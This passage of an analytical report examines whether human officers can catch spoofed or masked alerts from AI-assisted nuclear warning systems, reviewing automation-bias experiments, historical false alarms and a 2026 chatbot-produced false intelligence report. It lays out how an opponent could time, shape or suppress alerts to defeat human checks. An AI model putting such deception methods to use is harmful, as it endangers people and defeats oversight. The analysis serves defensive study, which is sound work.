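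Of the people who had seen the AI succeed every time, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail earlier. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so they probably represent eleven, three and four launches. With so few launches, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the group with the reliable AI and the group without AI runs from about 5 to about 41 percentage points.

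This comparison suits the question of containment because a group without the system saw the same indicators. With the system, the chance of treating a nonexistent attack as real more than tripled. The participants who launched on the AI's advice could also see all 25 indicators, so access to other evidence was not enough to protect them.

The result for the group that had seen an earlier failure fits the odds calculation. Four successes had given people some grounds for confidence, and one conspicuous mistake removed those grounds. This is a problem for dependable warning systems, because their crews will rarely see them fail. Romeo and Conti report that an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera reached a similar conclusion, that higher accuracy strengthened trust and so made automation bias more likely. Whether staged failures in training could protect real officers is a separate question.

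The study has serious limits. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and 9% had a military affiliation. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so some of the effect may come from confident advice in general rather than from AI. Participants also chose whether to launch a strike, whereas most officers in a warning centre assess reports and pass them on. Real officers might be more careful because the stakes are real, but they might also defer more because they would have seen years of good advice rather than four examples.

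The researcher ran two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through the same crises, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI assessment. When they received one and all the earlier assessments had been right, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a second program reading the first one's output would catch a spoofed alert.

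### Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a simpler military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

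Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with a middling background changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. These figures include changes where good advice corrected a mistake, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did.

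People were also slightly more likely to follow the AI, by under two percentage points, if the researchers said it had undergone "extensive testing and training". The description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. Any warning system that enters service will come with such a description, but tests against ordinary errors can justify it, and those tests do not reduce *s*.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured commission errors, in which a participant follows wrong AI advice, only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets made these errors in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. After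 adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The adjusted rates are about twice as high, which seems to be mostly because the two pairs of figures count different rounds. The first pair comes from 516 cadet trials and 1,592 civilian trials, about the number one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. The adjusted rates use only the rounds with wrong advice, which would be about half as many. The adjusted rates are therefore the better guide to how people might treat a spoofed output.

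Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice. They found it in 44.4% of cadet trials and 45.1% of civilian trials, and concluded that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures probably overstate the aversion, because they count any failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI, points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

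The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, but only 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. A commander would normally welcome greater trust in a well-tested adviser, but that trust makes false output more persuasive if an opponent has corrupted the system.

The cadets were volunteers from one introductory course, not serving warning officers. They were also better at the task than the civilians (77% correct in practice against 52%), although the adjustment accounts for some of that difference. The study is still the best available evidence that people with military training can resist bad advice, at least when they can check it.

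### When people cannot easily check the advice

The cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, but an officer looking at a spoofed track may have no such reference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had only their own uncertain memory to weigh against the advice. The task was a simulated drone mission, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online.

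In each of twelve trials, eight images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but never told them whether any answer was correct.

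Participants reversed their first identification in 58.3% of laboratory cases and 67.3% of online cases when the robot's advice contradicted it. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's advice was random, and it lowered accuracy this much because participants' first answers were usually right, so advice that contradicted them was usually wrong.

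Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which seems only partly fair. Participants began with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100 and could not discover that the advice was random. Someone that unsure can reasonably follow an adviser who seems competent. In the laboratory, people who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49, against 66 for those who kept them. An opponent would therefore have more success misleading officers who were already unsure.

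Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. If officers are similarly reluctant to kill, a spoofed attack might be less likely to persuade them than the masking of a real one. Holbrook and colleagues stress, however, that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

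*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for twelve of the remaining forty. An opponent who waited for officers to trust a warning system before attacking it would produce a similar pattern.

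Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. All of them could see the whole image and were trained to read it. However, the drop does not directly measure how well limiting a system to advice contains its errors, because the comparison does not include radiologists working without the system. They might have misjudged some of the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions even unaided.

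*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between people given wrong guidance and people given none. In the study, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong for 40 of the faces. On average, they agreed with the wrong guidance for 17.9 faces when it was presented as coming from an AI, and for 16.7 when it was presented as coming from people. In an earlier study, people without guidance had misjudged about a third of such faces, or 13 in 40, so the wrong guidance seems to have added about four or five errors. This effect is much smaller than the one Holbrook and colleagues found, and it shows that the raw rate of agreement with wrong advice can exaggerate the advice's effect.

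Low stakes may exaggerate the effect of false advice too. In the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance also fell steeply when predictions were inaccurate, but mistakes had no consequences, which may have encouraged people to agree without looking closely.

Pearson and colleagues' two figures are close enough for chance to explain the difference, and West Point cadets also treated human and AI advisers alike. A false report from a respected human analyst might therefore be about as persuasive as one from a machine. The evidence is mixed, since Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people relied more on AI advice even when it contradicted other information. Either way, adding an advisory system to a warning centre gives an opponent another source to corrupt, and that source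 can mislead officers even if they find it only about as believable as a colleague.

### Whether expertise protects officers

A fair defence of the advisory role is that warning officers are trained professionals, while most of these participants were not. Romeo and Conti find broad agreement that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. In one of the studies they review, Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds with an AI aid. Those with specific training in wound care or better initial diagnoses were less likely to agree with false recommendations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible to wrong advice.

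*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the clearest case of complete resistance to false alerts. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, and in some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Containment requires the resistance that the very experienced readers showed, so the result is encouraging, but it rests on very few people.

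Other experts did much worse. In a study by Bond and colleagues that Romeo and Conti summarise, wrong automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows reading heart traces from about 85% to 42%, and that of other physicians from 86% to 27%. Scepticism did not reliably help either, since Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists relied on AI advice even though they rated it as lower in quality. Experience usually reduces the effect of a false alert, but the reduction ranges from nearly total to modest.

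Where warning officers fall in this range may depend on what the advisory system does. Regular practice with real launches could make them as hard to mislead about a single missile as the most experienced aneurysm readers were about a scan. But they have no experience of a real nuclear attack, so an officer might catch a classifier's mistake about a single track and still accept a false fused assessment that an attack is under way.

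The West Point cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer in a warning centre often sees the alert first and forms a view afterwards. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging for themselves were significantly more likely to side with it when it was wrong. The cadets' rate of 8.3% may therefore be too low for officers who see the alert first.

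Romeo and Conti list three studies that found no general automation bias. In one of them, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, observed something similar when analysts, former military advisers and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. The workshop produced no error rates, so it cannot show how strong the tendency is. If officers share it, a spoofed attack would be more likely to convince them during a crisis in which they already expect an attack than on a quiet day.

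### A low error rate against an opponent who can choose

The cadets' 8.3% rate is an average across confident and unsure participants, with advice that arrived at no particular moment. An opponent could time a false alert for when a judgement is most likely to go wrong, such as when the crew is tired and the evidence is ambiguous. The rate could be well above 8.3% in those conditions, and the opponent might need only one success.

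An opponent might also try more than once. Suppose that officers accept each spoofed alert with probability 0.083 and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.083)^10 ≈ 0.58.

The chance is still about 33% with the unadjusted cadet rate of 3.9%, and about 87% with the adjusted civilian rate of 18.2%. So a rate that looks low for one decision can add up to a high chance over a campaign.

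Assuming that a crew judges each alert independently probably overstates the opponent's chances. A crew that has just caught one spoofed alert would presumably trust the next one less, as the people in the thesis experiment did after a single failure, though its trust might fall only slightly if it took the first alert for an ordinary glitch. But a collapse in trust would help the opponent in another way, because officers who have dismissed nine false alerts may also dismiss a tenth that is real. Containment has to prevent that mistake too, so repeated spoofing could defeat it even if no officer ever believed a false alert.

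None of these experiments included an opponent. The researchers set the wrong advice at random or on a schedule, and nobody tried to find out what a particular person would believe and when. None tested serving warning officers who had used a system successfully for years. Research on nuclear decisions is still largely theoretical. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues from behavioural theory and reported uses of targeting software in Gaza and Ukraine that AI advice may push leaders towards escalation. The existing rates show that false advice can move people a good deal, but they are not estimates of how often a nuclear spoof would succeed.

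The experiments also measured individuals, whereas several people must accept a missile warning before it reaches a president. If three officers each had a 0.083 probability of accepting a spoofed alert and judged it independently, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 attempts. If they looked at the same display and the junior two deferred to the senior one, the rate could be close to one in twelve. No study here shows where a real warning team would fall between these figures. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that hierarchy can silence dissent and that the most confident speakers often shape a group's decision, which suggests that full independence is unlikely.

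However, a colleague who does object may have considerable influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, in almost the same proportion whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, people who readily follow one recommendation may be just as easily persuaded to abandon it. In a warning centre, this would help only if someone had grounds to object and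 enough time to be heard.

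## Whether officers have the time and the independent evidence to catch a false alert

An officer can catch a false alert only if they have a reason to doubt it, a source of evidence that the deception has not affected, and enough time to check that source before the decision window closes. An officer who doesn't doubt the alert is unlikely to check a second source, and one who sees only the corrupted display has nothing to compare it with.

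### How long a check takes

How long a check takes depends on where the error entered the system. If software corrupted good sensor data before it reached the officer, the satellite's original data will show no launch, and an officer with a direct feed can see that almost at once. If the satellite data are wrong, the officer has to wait for radar. An empty radar screen means little until a real missile would have risen above the radar's horizon, which takes minutes after a launch from a silo in Russia.

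Suppose the alert reaches the officer *a* minutes after the supposed launch, and the independent evidence becomes informative at minute *r*. Comparing the two takes *c* minutes, and the president then needs *d* minutes to decide. If *L* is the last moment to order a response, the check is in time when

max(*a*, *r*) + *c* + *d* ≤ *L*.

The table applies this to the approximate warning timeline. The two minutes for the comparison and the radar time for the submarine missile are both assumptions. The actual radar time varies with the launch point.

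| Minutes after the supposed launch | ICBM from Russia | Submarine missile fired near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the officer (*a*) | 2 | 2 |
| Radar evidence becomes informative (*r*) | 10 | 5 |
| Crew finishes comparing | 12 | 7 |
| Last moment to order the silo missiles out (*L*) | 25 | 10 |
| Time left for the president | 13 | 3 |

The president would hear the result of the radar check with about thirteen minutes left for an ICBM, but only three for a submarine missile. A comparison that took five minutes instead of two would use up those three minutes. The check is much quicker if the satellite data are sound and only the software is wrong. The crew could then finish at minute 4, leaving the president six minutes even for a submarine missile. A president could also choose to wait, but an officer can't count on that.

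Officials have already received a report of an attack that left only minutes to decide. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre told Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A radar had generated the false report after detecting a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Had the launch been real, much of the time to respond would have passed before the report reached the White House staff.

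### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The declassified record of false alarms is the best evidence that officers can catch such errors. Much of it comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Four command posts shared the warning data at the time: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and silo missiles; the Pentagon centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results.

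On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The usual name for this, the training tape incident, is imprecise. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure in months of testing, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

In a memorandum to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained that NORAD's operators could not tell at first that the attack was false. But within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence that could not fit a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the working radars showed nothing, although NORAD's display had more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. An emergency conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes. A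 short Air Force history, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment. The two extra minutes would hardly matter for an ICBM, but they are a fifth of the window for a submarine missile.

By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft were in the air, though the president was not aboard. Accounts disagree on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. Brown told Carter that they had not. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went to heightened alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks and had the best access, but he also had reason to reassure the president. Some of the disagreement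 may be about wording, since missile crews could have received a preliminary warning without anyone formally changing their alert level.

The next alarms came from a faulty chip in a device that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent routine messages to test its lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the sequence on 3 June 1980:

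| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200; no other command post shows any |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The emergency conference ends |
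| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Although officers no longer believed the alert, formally closing the incident took 32 minutes, slightly longer than an ICBM's flight.

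The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Programmers had already installed a change meant to recognise the error, but it did not work in time, and bomber crews started their engines again. SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

People further from the sensors had less evidence. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The archive dates the call to November 1979, but June 1980 seems more likely, because the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, while the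 one on 3 June began at 2:26 and produced similar missile counts. Brzezinski saw no sensor data and was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. He didn't call Carter because other people had checked the other warning systems and Odom's third call came in time.

Officers' regular practice with ambiguous data probably helped. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four situations went on to the next level, the threat assessment conference, and none reached the level that includes the president. These figures support Brown's conclusion after the November alarm that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

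### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The two best-known Russian cases ended safely, but they give weaker support to the idea that independent evidence protects against false alerts. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how the new Soviet warning satellites reported several missile launches from American silo fields shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the silo fields lined up so that sunlight reflected strongly off high clouds.

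According to Forden, Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass the alarm on, so no forces moved. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet training had stressed that an American attack would be massive. Forden doesn't mention Petrov checking a second sensor first, so catching the false alarm seems to have depended almost entirely on the first condition, a reason to doubt. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the glare had been reported as hundreds of missiles instead of a handful.

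On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a real rocket and misread its purpose. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile sent to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but this evidently did not prevent the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that the alarm had led to the first use of the nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with military advisers.

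Forden infers that Yeltsin's display showed no wider attack, because Russia's satellites were watching the American silo fields continuously. This evidence was independent of the radar, but it could show only that no massive strike had begun from those silos, not that the single rocket off Norway was harmless. If officials feared that the rocket would prepare the way for an attack, an empty satellite screen would have reassured them only until that attack was due.

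Forden estimates that each of these alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes. The Pentagon's timings show that the 3 June 1980 alarm took much longer to close, so the estimate may be rough for the Russian cases too.

### Which clues a deceiver could remove

Six of these alarms were serious, and none led to a launch: October and November 1979, two in June 1980, 1983 and 1995. If we treat them as independent trials, six successes out of six are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39%. More importantly, all six were accidents, and an opponent would presumably try not to leave the clues that showed these alarms were false.

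| Clue | Alarm in which it helped | Whether an opponent could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few missiles for a real attack | 1983 | Yes, because the opponent chooses what the false report contains |
| Numbers that follow no logical pattern | June 1980 | Yes |
| Different attacks on different screens | June 1980 | Yes, if the error enters before the data go out to the command posts |
| A calm political situation | November 1979 | Yes, by waiting for a crisis |
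| A new system that officers did not yet trust | Possibly 1983 | Yes, by waiting until the system has a good record |
| Sensors that show no missiles | November 1979 and June 1980 | Only by also deceiving the sensors, or the software through which officers see their data |

Prior knowledge helped in a smaller incident too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a test on 6 March in which an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, set a switch that sent test data out as real. Everyone involved had known about the test for 72 hours and recognised the problem immediately, but an opponent would give officers no advance notice of an attack.

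The November 1979 alarm comes closest to a deliberate deception, because somebody had designed the scenario to look like a Soviet attack. Wright points out that it appeared at all four command posts and looked like an all-out strike. Nothing on the displays showed that it was false, but officers very quickly exposed it by checking satellite and radar data that the simulation had not altered. This is good evidence that officers with unaltered sensor data can catch even a convincing false attack.

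Their initial scepticism also mattered, and Wright attributes some of it to low tension between the two countries. Within months the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. In March 1980, for example, a Soviet submarine exercise in the Pacific launched four missiles, and the possible path of one included part of the United States. If a false alarm had coincided with that exercise, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and officers would have needed longer to work out that these were not the missiles in the false alarm.

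### Errors that officers caught late or missed

American Patriot air-defence crews had less time and less information during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

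The inquiry also explains why the crew had so little to check the alert against. The Tornado did not return the signal that would have identified it as friendly, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. None of the three conditions held, but a person still decided to fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

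Neither shootdown resulted from an adversarial attack. Patriot's classification software followed written rules, and operators could set parts of the system to fire automatically, so it was not purely advisory. The comparison is useful mainly because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide. A missile-warning officer usually has longer, and has colleagues in other command posts with their own data. Without those advantages, the officer would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

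More time did not prevent a near miss in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report described it as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

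A Special Operations Command analyst had asked the chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. The error appears to be an ordinary chatbot mistake, and no one is known to have planted it. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgement of a boarding that never took place.

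The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An analyst has some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but a report in the usual format looks like ordinary analysis, so readers elsewhere had lost the most obvious reason to doubt it. They could also easily have mistaken wide circulation for wide agreement. The underlying intelligence existed all along, so somebody could have checked it earlier. Israel National News does not explain what finally prompted officials to look, so it is hard to tell whether a procedure worked or the United States was lucky.

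### What time pressure does to reliance

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles using different kinds of AI assistance, both with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and which kinds helped them most, but its effects varied from person to person. People's general tendency to follow wrong advice was a key predictor of how they used each kind.

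Swaroop and colleagues also point out that following the AI saves time, so it is sensible when the AI is probably right. A warning officer could reason the same way. If checking takes most of the remaining minutes and the system has been right for years, accepting the alert early gives the president more time. An opponent who had corrupted the system would benefit from this reasoning.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They found that people who had more time to consider an AI's prediction were better at moving away from a wrong one. This suggests that extra time helps, but the participants already had the information they needed. A warning officer who is still waiting for radar data may gain nothing from another minute of thought.

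The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how warning crews behave in a real decision window better than laboratory studies do. The crews quickly doubted those alarms, but they also had other people to call and sensor data that plainly contradicted the display, which laboratory participants given an AI recommendation usually lack.

### When one model supplies every confirmation

Each time American officers caught a false alert, they relied on sensor data that had not passed through the faulty component. In June 1980 SAC received warnings of submarine-launched missiles twice, once directly from the satellites and radars and once through NORAD. The faulty chip affected only the messages from NORAD, so officers could compare the two. They could not have checked warnings from the older ICBM radars this way, because those radars reported only to NORAD.

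A learned component that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data could stop officers from checking one source against another. An officer might see a screen with three lines: the satellites detect launches, the radars detect objects on matching paths, and intelligence reports support an attack. If each line came from a separate system, an opponent would have to deceive all three to fake this screen, but if one model produced every line, deceiving that model might be enough.

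An officer who treats confirmations produced by the same error as independent can greatly overestimate the probability of attack. Suppose the odds of attack are 1 to 1,000 before the alert, and each confirmation is ten times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds by 1,000, which raises the probability of attack to about 50%. If all three result from a single error, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds should be multiplied by only 10 and the probability is about 1%. An officer who counted all three would overestimate the probability by a factor of about fifty, despite reasoning correctly from what is on the screen.

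Confirmations can lose their independence even when the raw data are separate. A model may weigh one sensor so heavily that false satellite data outweigh an empty radar screen. It may also use one sensor's data to interpret the other's. After a satellite reports a launch, for example, the software may search the matching part of the radar data and accept a faint echo that it would otherwise have discarded. The radar data are genuine in that case, but they count as confirmation only because of the satellite report. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot likewise drew on two kinds of source, and the finished report presented a single conclusion.

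Fusing sensor data by machine could also help officers catch a false alert. Officers already combine the data in their heads, slowly and under stress, while a good fusion model could flag within seconds that the satellites report 200 missiles and the radars detect none. If the missiles' flight time is short, officers might have no time for any check without that speed. If designers require both sensors to agree before the model reports an attack, an opponent has to deceive both sensors or find a weakness in the model itself. Fusion becomes dangerous when the fused assessment replaces the separate feeds on the officer's screen, because the officer can then no longer tell whether the model has weighed them sensibly.

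In its repairs of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer that gave all the command posts the same information, and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. The switch removed the confusing differences between screens, but those differences had been one of the three clues that exposed the fault. A designer of a modern system would have similar reasons to make every screen agree, and doing so would remove the same clue.

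### Harm short of a launch

Forces can already be in motion by the time officers reject a false alert, even if they reject it within minutes. In June 1980, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft in under two minutes. The Department of Defense explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, so crews have to start moving before anyone can be sure. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post also took off, because the emergency conference automatically triggered its takeoff. According to Hart and Goldwater's timeline, this happened after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

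An opponent could therefore cause alert measures without fooling anyone for long. The other side may see those measures and cannot easily tell that a false alarm caused them, because bombers with their engines running look much the same whether the crews fear an attack or are preparing one.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not known of it at the time. The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American measures or learned of them from the newspapers. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert as a threat and respond with an alert of their own. An unnamed US defence official would not rule out such a chain reaction, and could only hope that Soviet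 safeguards were as good as American ones.

The risk would have been greater a few years later. According to Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's main task from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Some senior Soviet officials feared in 1983 that NATO would use an exercise as cover for a strike. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Bomber crews running to their aircraft in autumn 1983 would have been the kind of sign Soviet intelligence was looking for.

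Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater thought that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980, and considered the bomber alert prudent. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, said that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because a country can be many steps from a launch and still alarm its opponent.

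Brown also told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead crews to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed such stray data.

SAC changed one procedure in response. Before June 1980, the duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare the data from NORAD with the data arriving directly from the sensors. This makes a needless alert less likely but leaves the bombers slightly less time to escape. If a single learned component supplied both sets of data, an attack on it could put the same false report in both, and the officer would then use that time without catching the error.

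## Whether officers can notice an alert that has been suppressed

The SAC officers who had to compare two sets of data after June 1980 had an alert to look at, but when a launch is masked, officers see a screen that looks normal. A crew that overlooks the launch makes an omission error, a failure to act or look because the system gave no alert. To avoid the error, someone has to search for a launch without any sign that there is one.

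### Where a launch can disappear

How much a search could achieve depends on where the deception takes effect.

| What the deception changes | Where the launch still shows | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned component's judgement | In the sensor's raw data | An operator who opens the raw data or the rejected tracks |
| What the sensor picks up | In other kinds of sensor, if anywhere | A radar crew, some minutes later |
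| The data between sensor and screen | In copies that travelled by another route | A ground station or command post with its own feed |

If the deception fools only the learned component, the satellite has still recorded the plume. The software may have classified it as sunlight on cloud, but an operator looking at the infrared data could see a bright point that climbs and accelerates. Older software running on the same data might report it too. Officers have their best chance of noticing a suppressed alert in this case, but the advisory system can also do the most harm, because a crew working from the sensor data alone would probably have seen the launch.

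If the deception changes what the satellite picks up, the raw data contain no recognisable launch, so a crew working without software would miss it too. The advisory system then passes the test of containment, because officers are no worse off than they would be without it. Their main protection is radar, and they would have to wait about ten minutes for it to detect an ICBM from Russia.

Someone could also alter the data after the satellite records them but before they reach the screen. The officer at that screen cannot tell the altered data from data showing no attack, but a correct copy may exist at the ground station or in another command post. In June 1980, officers exposed a fault partly because screens at different command posts did not match. A masked attack could produce a similar mismatch, with missiles on one screen and none on the others. Officers who knew the history of false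 alarms might reasonably conclude that the screen showing missiles was faulty.

### How far silence should reassure an officer

A quiet screen is evidence too, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. With *h* and *f* again standing for the chance of an alert with and without an attack, a silent shift gives

odds of attack afterwards = odds before × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*).

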